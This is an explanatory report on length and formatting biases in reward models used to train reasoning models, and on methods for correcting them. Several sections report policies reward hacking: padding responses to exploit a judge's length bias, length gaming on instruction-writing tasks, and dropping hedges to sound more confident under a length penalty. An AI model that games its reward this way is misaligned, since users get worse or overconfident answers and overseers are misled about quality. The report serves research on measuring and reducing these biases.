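# Length and formatting biases in rewards for reasoning models, and their control in ranking-based rewards

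## How responses are scored and compared during training

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a procedure gives each response a numerical score, and training updates the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and to make chat models more helpful. A well-known side effect is that responses often grow longer during training, or fill with lists, headings and bold type, while the answers get no better. Several mechanisms can cause this, and distinguishing them requires knowing where the scores come from and how training uses them.

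### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and its response is everything it writes to a prompt. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the dimensions of a real step, from the training of a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy receives 32 questions and samples 16 responses to each, 512 in all. Each response may run to 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words), a ceiling that DeepSeek later doubled. Because sampling is random, the 16 responses to a question differ in method, in length and often in their final answer. They form a group. Each gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards of a group of size $G$ into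 advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a group of four responses receives rewards of 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.79, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, so the policy becomes more likely to produce the first two responses and less likely to produce the last two. The size of the advantage determines how strong the update is. Neither depends on a response's absolute quality. The third response may be adequate, but training still makes it less likely because its reward is below the group average.

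Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 3.60, 3.55, 3.45 and 3.40 would have given the same four advantages, although the gaps are a tenth as large. Among responses of nearly equal quality, a slight but systematic bias in the scores, such as one related to length, can therefore steer the update as strongly as a real difference in quality does elsewhere. The signal vanishes only when all rewards in a group are equal. (Many implementations, including that of *OR Else* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero or nearly zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states more broadly that a reward which gives most of a group the same score pushes the advantages towards zero, however many of those responses were wrong. That holds for the majority, but the exceptions can still have large advantages.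 If one response in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each failure has an advantage of −0.26 and the success has 3.87.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate model to predict the reward at each point in the text, and its advantages vary from token to token. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's mean as its baseline. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, it then applies a single advantage to every token of the response. The reward is usually just as coarse. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call it an outcome-level reward when one number, given at the end, covers the complete response. So if a response wins its group, the update reinforces the decisive step and the three paragraphs of padding around it alike. (How the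 loss averages over the tokens of long and short responses can add a push towards length of its own, whatever the rewards are.)

### Where the reward comes from

For some tasks, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a program or rule that checks an answer. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a verifier for about 26,000 mathematics questions that gives a response 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases check the response. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, raising the score without doing the task any better, which is known as reward hacking. A verifier like this one is hard to exploit, and its reward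 does not depend on length, since a correct answer earns 1 whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000. But it only works when the answer can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions for that reason, and tasks such as writing a cover letter have no reference answer.

Where no verifier will do, a judge has to score the response, meaning another model. The classical judge is a reward model trained on human preferences. People see several responses to a prompt and rank them, developers break the rankings into pairs, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The standard recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

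$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model puts the probability of that preference at 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31.

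This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and proves that raising both scores by the same amount, even an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, does not change any predicted preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that with enough comparisons the learned reward approaches the true one, but only up to an additive constant. A response that scores 3.2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2.1 on another. This is not a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant that all responses to a prompt share. The subtraction does not cancel effects that vary within the group, such as a length bias, since responses to the same prompt nearly always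 differ in length.

A more recent kind of judge, the generative reward model, writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open reasoning model, takes a conversation and two candidate responses and reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trained this judge with GRPO too. Its reward falls with every point of distance between its scores and the reference labels, and drops by a further 10 if the output breaks the required format. Because such judges tend to favour one position in the pair, the training data contain every pair in both orders. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge of the same design. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies for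 the view that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to hack. Turning comparisons of two responses into a reward for each of sixteen takes further design choices.

Developers can also use a prompt to tell a generative judge what to value. The judge prompt in the DeepSeek-R1 supplement has the model write its own answer first, then correct any mistakes in the two candidate responses. The model must then consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise, and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from a significant win for one to a significant win for the other. Guo and colleagues collected four verdicts on each pair, shuffling the order of the responses, then averaged them and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. They also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the whole dataset. They then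 trained a conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, on the resulting 66,000 pairs. The instruction to value concision therefore influenced the policy indirectly, to the extent that this score reflected it.

### The reasoning trace and the answer

A reasoning model's response consists of a reasoning trace, in which the model works towards an answer, and the answer itself, which is meant for the user to read. DeepSeek's prompt template specifies one pair of tags for the trace and another for the answer. A rule-based format reward, weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer, encourages the model to keep its reasoning inside the trace tags.

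Many judges receive only the answer. A verifier for mathematics compares only the final result with the reference, and the generative judge of *Nemotron 3 Nano* also scores only the answer. Guo and colleagues gave their helpfulness model only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but gave their safety model the whole response because the reasoning trace can also contain harmful content.

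The judge sees only the final answer, but the advantage applies to the reasoning trace as well. A good answer therefore reinforces the whole trace, including detours and repeated checks, and the reward does not measure whether they were needed. When NVIDIA trained with the judge's scores alone, responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the trace. *Nemotron 3 Nano* rightly distinguishes this from reward hacking, since the judge never saw the extra reasoning and could not have been influenced by it.

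### Length bias, useful length and length inflation

A judge has a length bias if its reward changes when the length of a response changes and the quality does not. In symbols, for pairs of responses to the same prompt that are equally good and differ only in length, the bias is

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{long}}) - r(x, y_{\text{short}})\big]$$

A positive value means that the judge overpays for length, a negative one that it overpays for brevity.

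In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) turned this definition into a test. They used school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to hold fixed, and collected three solutions to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased judge should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded. The judge may still take length into account, but length alone should never make it prefer a wrong answer. All five reward models they tested failed to some degree, though not all in the same direction, and several newer ones gave the padded solutions lower scores.

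*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why correlating length with reward across existing responses is a misleading measure of length bias. If the longer responses also happen to be more helpful, the correlation mixes the two effects, and more data will not separate them. A judge that ignores length can then look biased. *RATE* instead uses a language model to rewrite each response, with the aim of changing only the attribute in question. The rewriting model also fixes typos and tidies the layout, so *RATE* rewrites twice. For length, it compares a shortened response with one that has been shortened and then lengthened again. Both contain the rewriter's incidental changes, which cancel out if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. That assumption seems safer for sentiment than for length, since a model told to shorten a text may drop a step that it will not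 put back when told to expand it. *CoLD* (2025) applies the same causal reasoning to judges that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, letting length vary while it holds the other factor in the score at a fixed reference value.

Longer responses can still be better. A hard proof needs more steps than an easy sum, and a judge that scores a longer proof higher because it covers a case the shorter one missed is measuring quality. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition as its responses grew steadily longer. Guo and colleagues credit part of the gain to checking and backtracking in the extra tokens. They also acknowledge that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions, where the added length is wasted.

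Length inflation is an increase in response length over training without a matching gain in quality. It differs from length bias, which is a judge's tendency to score longer responses higher, and either can occur without the other. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trace length inflation to different causes depending on how responses are scored. With a learned reward model, the policy exploits the model's length bias. A verifier has no such bias to exploit, but the policy still writes ever longer reasoning for a slightly better chance of being correct. Removing length bias from the judge would therefore prevent only the first kind of inflation.

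### Formatting bias

Similarly, a judge has a formatting bias if its reward changes when someone adds or removes lists, bold type or headings without changing the content or its quality. As with length, rewarding formatting is legitimate when it improves the answer, for example when a table makes a comparison of six products much easier to follow. DeepSeek's reward for putting the reasoning inside tags is not a formatting bias either, because the developers explicitly chose to reward that structure.

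Length and formatting biases are hard to measure separately. Headings and bullet points add tokens, and a language model asked only to expand a text will often add formatting too. If an experiment changes both, researchers cannot tell which one affected the reward.

A bonus for brevity is the obvious way to reduce excess length, but it can teach the model to prefer worse answers. Suppose that the third response in the group of four from the beginning, with a reward of 3.0, is the shortest and earns a one-point bonus for this. The rewards become 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.5, and the third response's advantage rises from −0.63 to +0.33. Training now reinforces a response that the judge scored below the group's average, and does so as strongly as it reinforces the better response with 4.0. The reward therefore needs a way to favour brevity without raising worse answers to the level of better ones.

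## Judges that reward longer answers

In the comparisons that developers usually use to train reward models, the longer response wins somewhat more often. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response was preferred in three public datasets. It was preferred in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; 59.6 per cent in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided; and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a set of machine-written dialogues.

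The reward models trained on the data had a much stronger preference for longer answers than the data itself, where the imbalance could simply mean that longer answers are a little better. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean that reward rises linearly with length. The WebGPT model agreed with the human choice on only 61.5 per cent of test pairs.

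To find the source of the exaggeration, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had nearly always scored the longer response higher, and it had also done so in most of its confident mistakes. It had apparently learned to favor length from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer response happened to be the correct choice.

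In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a confounder, a nuisance feature that correlates with both the content of a response and the annotators' choice. A reward model can score well on held-out test data by relying on length, because the test data come from the same annotators and contain the same correlation. This stops working once the policy being trained starts to write responses unlike those in the data.

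Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter policies against their reward models with PPO. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, and less steeply on the other datasets. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the responses into 20-token bins by length and compared rewards only within each bin. This left 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange figure is probably higher because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit.

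Their best-known experiment did away with the judge. They replaced it with a formula that depends only on length,

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the response hits a target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD). Simulated annotators, a panel of prompted OpenAI models, compared the results with the responses of the starting model. The table gives the win rates against that model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

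| Dataset | Starting length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The formula performed within two points of the learned reward models. The simulated annotators may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than training on the formula did, but these won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the penalty PPO training usually includes for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy may have reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. When they removed it, the win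 rates on these two datasets fell to 53 and 51 per cent. Part of the gain from the length reward therefore probably came from real content.

These judges are old and small by current standards, but the exploitation persists with newer models and with GRPO. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO, its answers doubled in length.

### Current reward models

Developers of newer reward models curate their training data to remove the preference for length. The padded-solution test of Fein and colleagues measures how often a judge scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, and its results show that this curation has a visible effect but goes somewhat too far. The first two columns of figures below are for the original judges, and the last two are for the same judges after a correction.

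| Judge | Concise solution | Padded solution | Concise, corrected | Padded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa judge cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length. When it picks the correct one, it does so mostly because that solution is longer. The four newer judges pick the correct solution 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often when it is padded, so they often prefer a shorter incorrect one.

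Yet on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, the same four judges give higher scores to longer responses, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The two results are compatible because the benchmark's longer responses may well be better on average, whereas the padded solutions differ from the concise ones almost only in length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for a standard reward model, which falls to 0.468 after the paper's correction. Differences in response quality may also explain part of that correlation and its fall.

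The benchmark figures also pool responses to many different prompts, while GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues therefore sampled 64 responses to each of several hundred general instructions and computed the correlation for each instruction separately. The average correlations were far smaller, from −0.06 for the AllenAI judge to +0.17 for DeBERTa. A weak correlation can still matter in training because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when a group's scores are close.

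Their correction works inside the judge. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its activation vector $h$, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity, and the corrected judge scores the response from

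$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

which has no component along $p$. As the table shows, this closed most of the gap for every judge except Skywork-Llama-8B, where a fairly small gap shrank only slightly. On RewardBench2 the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa and rose a little for the newer judges, as one would expect if they had been penalising length. Average accuracy on that benchmark slipped from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

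Each judge also chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems. The average share of correct choices rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. DeBERTa accounted for all of the gain, improving by 3.6 points, while the newer judges changed by 0.2 points or less. Removing the remaining variation with length does not seem to help much, at least in mathematics, when a judge's scores already vary little with length among responses to the same prompt.

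### Longer instructions and higher scores

Length made a large difference to a policy's score in *How2Everything* (2026). Chang, Lo and colleagues used GRPO to train models to write step-by-step instructions for practical goals, such as selling a share in an apartment or glazing nuts in a slow cooker. An 8-billion-parameter judge compared the instructions with a reference procedure from the web and looked for a critical failure, meaning an omission, error or vagueness serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. The reward was 1 if the judge found no critical failure and 0 otherwise. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5 per cent of 200 test cases.

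Because they expected the policy to exploit length, Chang and colleagues added a second reward based on the ratio $r$ of the response's length to the reference's:

$$R_{\text{len}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r-1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\left(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response within 20 per cent of the reference length gets the full amount, and one that is 1.53 times as long gets about 0.13. (A third reward checks the numbering of the steps.)

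Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, passed the judge on 38.5 per cent of test goals before training. Training with the length reward raised this to 48.6 per cent, with responses averaging 97 tokens, the same as the references. Training without the length reward raised it to 67.0 per cent, with responses averaging 149 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, passing on 43.5 per cent of goals at 98 tokens with the length reward and 54.4 per cent at 130 tokens without it.

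Chang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as length gaming. Their early experiments provide some direct evidence, since rewriting instructions more verbosely while trying to add no information could raise the score. But their list of common failures suggests that verbosity may not explain the whole 18-point gap. Many instructions failed because they left out times, quantities or temperatures. For example, one model's recipe for the glazed nuts left out when to use high or low heat and when to take the lid off, and the judge rightly failed it. Supplying those details takes more words, and a policy held to 97 tokens, with one concise sentence per step, has less room for them.

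In a rough calculation, length alone predicts a pass rate very close to the one observed for the longer responses. Using ordinary outputs of Qwen3-8B, Chang and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplies the odds of passing by 1.015, with the topic, the number of steps and the number of listed resources held constant. An extra 53 points multiply the odds by about 2.2, which would raise the pass rate from 48.6 per cent to 68 per cent. The observed rate was 67.0 per cent. However, the estimated effect of length includes useful detail as well as padding, so the calculation cannot show how much of the increase came from each.

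Better evidence would come from removing the padding from the 149-token responses, or padding the 97-token ones, and scoring them again. Chang and colleagues had two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, re-score the responses from the runs with the length reward, and both sets of scores confirmed an improvement of 8 to 9 points for Qwen3-8B. They describe the runs without that reward as preliminary and give no outside scores for them, so it is unknown how much of the 18 points came from lost content.

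### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Evaluators of finished models face the same problem. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. Developers soon found that verbosity raised the score. The baseline model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons against its own standard responses when told to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible.

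Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For an evaluated model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$ with responses $z_m$ and $z_b$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\operatorname{len}(z_m) - \operatorname{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

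where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The $\theta$ terms stand for the general quality of the two models, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction, and $\phi_{m,b}$ for the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so that each additional token matters less once the difference is large. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions.

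If the quality terms add up to 0.2, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the evaluated model's response is one standard deviation longer, the predicted win probability is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.76)$, or 72 per cent. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55 per cent.

The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to game. The baseline model's scores under the two instructions became 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Only 38 models appear in both rankings, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

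The method treats everything that length contributes to the judge's preference as unwanted. If a model wins because its longer answers cover cases that the baseline's answers omit, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length and remove it. The method also uses one length coefficient per model for all instructions, although an extra 300 words may improve an answer to a legal question and be unwelcome in reply to a request for a synonym. A developer could also game the adjustment by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes those losses to brevity and removes them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$, which makes the regression attribute failures to the model first.

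*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares these win rates with human ones for several sets of GPT-4 responses. For a set meant to be of enhanced quality, the human win rate was 66.7 per cent, compared with 70.2 for raw AlpacaEval and 49.4 for the length-controlled version. For concise responses, the human figure was 10.8 per cent, the raw one 16.0 and the length-controlled one 35.2. The paper attributes this to the extra information that longer answers usually carry, which people value. It proposes instead comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length. With this method, the judge's win rate was within about one point of the human one in each set. This control is more convincing than the regression because it compares real answers of similar length, while the regression only estimates what the result would be at equal length. The human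 figures are also an imperfect standard, since nobody asked the annotators to ignore length and they may overvalue it themselves.

### Repairs to the judge

In training, length bias has to be corrected in the reward, and the most obvious place to start is the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until the longer response won half the time at every size of length difference. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where a policy trained against the new judge wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and won 57 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT, the new judge's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, at 0.62, even though the data were balanced.

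Other fixes let the model learn the shortcut, but in a component that developers later discard. Shen and colleagues train two reward models together and combine their scores to predict the human preference. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, and random noise added to its input destroys much of the meaning but leaves the length intact, so it can learn little besides length. Because this smaller model accounts for the effect of length, training pushes the main model less toward learning it. Only the main model provides the reward for PPO, and its scores were spread more evenly over short and long responses than those of an ordinary reward model.

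ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, separates length from the rest of the reward using a single network with two output heads that share an internal representation. Training makes one head's score follow length and keeps the other's uncorrelated with it. Only the second head's score is used to reward the policy.

After-the-fact calibration adjusts the scores without retraining the reward model, and it takes little compute. Huang and colleagues (2025) take a collection of scored responses, use regression on responses of similar length to estimate how much reward a given length usually brings, and subtract that amount. When Fein and colleagues compared this with their own method, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 over pooled responses to general instructions. Within the responses to a single instruction, however, the average size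 of the correlation was 0.12, slightly more than before the calibration, and for three of the five judges the correlation had changed from positive to negative. On mathematics problems, the calibrated judges picked a correct solution 61.2 per cent of the time, down from 62.1 per cent before calibration.

The likely reason is that a pooled estimate mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. If essay questions get long answers and high scores, while arithmetic questions get short answers and low scores, reward rises with length in the pooled data even if length makes no difference on any single question. Subtracting that rise creates a preference for short answers on every question. Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, this new bias directly affects the advantages.

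ODIN measures the relation between length and reward with a linear correlation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), let a small network work out the shape of the relation. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. The small network then receives only the length of each response and learns to produce a prediction $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward $r$. Finally they continue to train the reward model with the loss

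$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + |\rho(r,\hat r)|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of responses. The first term keeps the model faithful to human preferences, and the second pushes it away from anything that length alone could predict. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so that the small one can follow the bias as it changes. Before the correction, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, in some cases even falling slightly. A linear correction would take too much from long responses or too little from short ones.

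With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the ordinary reward model agreed with human choices on 80.7 per cent of test pairs in which people preferred the longer response, and on 56.9 per cent of those in which they preferred the shorter. ODIN narrowed the gap, with 78.6 and 59.5 per cent, and the fitted correction narrowed it further, with 73.6 and 65.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to label training pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on such pairs without sampling new responses. The policy trained on the ordinary model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 58.6 per cent and averaged 254 tokens per response. The policy trained with ODIN reached 58.9 per cent and 244 tokens, and the one trained with the fitted correction reached 62.2 per cent and 174 tokens.

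The improvement is clear, but the test was limited. The responses were short, and no policy was trained by reinforcement learning against the corrected judge. Thousands of steps of such training could have exposed any remaining weaknesses.

### When a correction removes quality

All these repairs aim for a reward that length cannot predict. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether that is the right target, because people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for them. On prompts where longer answers are better on average, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero would make the judge worse.

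Zhao and colleagues' corrected judge is less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer response. A judge that always picked the longer response would score 100 per cent on those pairs, so some loss is expected when that shortcut is removed. Overall agreement with human choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent. The policy trained on the corrected judge's labels also had a higher win rate without any length control, and did better on separate tests of conversation and instruction-following. For that dataset, at least, the correction removed more bias than quality.

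Another reply is to define the bias using pairs with the same content, as Fein and colleagues did with padded and concise solutions to the same problem. They had no such pairs for general instructions, so they used the two longest and the two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, which can differ in content as well as length. With four of the five judges, the responses chosen after correction beat those chosen before it in a length-controlled comparison. With the fifth, the AllenAI judge, they won only 46.2 per cent of the time. This was the only judge that already slightly favoured short responses, and the correction made its choices worse even though it brought the correlation with length closer to zero.

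Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a policy prevented from exploiting length may exploit something else. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy also began to express more confidence in its answers. Its accuracy on open factual questions fell, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

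The earlier results of Fein and colleagues suggest how this happens. All five of their judges gave answers lower scores for expressing uncertainty, even when the answers were wrong. Hedges also use tokens, so under a length penalty, a policy that drops them gets a higher score from the judge and a smaller penalty. The judge in this experiment was Skywork-Llama-8B, which had already penalised padding in the mathematics test, and a fixed penalty per token is cruder than the corrections described above. The result is a reason for caution about length corrections in general, but it does not show how ODIN or a fitted correction would perform.

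Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the usual check on a correction, scoring a fixed set of test responses with the corrected judge, cannot detect such failures. A correction that removes the bias, one that shifts it to another feature and one that removes real quality can all produce identical results on that set, even if evaluators know the true quality of every response in it. The corrected judges differ on responses outside the set, which the policy will go on to write. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on what policies produce when optimised against it, starting from at least two different models, and reporting changes in correctness, confidence and flattery along with length. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or damaging quality.

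## Reasoning that lengthens without the judge seeing it

Correcting the judge removes only one cause of length inflation. Responses also grow when the reward comes from a verifier or from a judge that reads only the answer. One reason is that the training algorithm averages over the tokens of a response in a way that can favour long incorrect responses. Another is that the reward usually doesn't penalise longer reasoning, so even a tiny benefit is enough to lengthen it.

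### Averaging over the tokens of a response

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. In its original form, it then averages over the tokens of each response, and after that over the responses in the group. Leaving aside the limits on large updates, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

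where $\pi$ is the policy and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$. The inner sum is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. Dividing it by $T_i$ therefore has the same effect as keeping the plain sum and replacing the advantage $A_i$ with $A_i/T_i$.

Suppose two failed responses, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token carries a penalty of 0.01 in the short response and 0.001 in the long one. Training makes both responses less likely, but it discourages the long one less, so among failures the policy drifts towards longer responses. Among successes it favours shorter ones, because with an advantage of +1, each token in a 100-token response gets ten times the reinforcement of a token in a 1,000-token response.

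The averaging gives every response the same total weight, but the gradient of the expected reward, which the algorithm is supposed to follow, contains the plain sum over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and conclude that the formula should not include the response's length. They also object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, since it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

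Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In the code, it divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, rather than by each response's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the erroneous division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although it isn't in PPO's published formula. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text window has the same length, so the division is harmless.

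To test the correction, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped growing. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's incorrect responses were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

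The experiment changed both divisions at once, so it cannot show exactly how much the length term contributed. Still, the difference appeared in the failures, as the derivation predicts. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the averaging may also have caused some of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many researchers took as a sign of emerging reasoning skill.

### Averaging over the whole group

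DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, averages the contributions of all tokens in the group. This amounts to dividing each response's summed contributions by the group's mean length instead of the response's own length. DAPO also has a separate penalty for overlong responses. The table shows the weight per token for a group with two successes and two failures, where the advantages are +1 and −1. For simplicity, the last column keeps these advantages, although Dr. GRPO would also drop the division by the standard deviation.

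| Response | Own length (GRPO) | Group's mean length, 550 (DAPO) | Constant, 2,000 (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0018 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0010 | +0.0018 | +0.0005 |
| Incorrect, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0018 | −0.0005 |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0018 | −0.0005 |

DAPO weights all tokens in a group equally. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts this rule for a model that chooses between brief and long reasoning. Under GRPO's rule, tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems, would get weaker updates.

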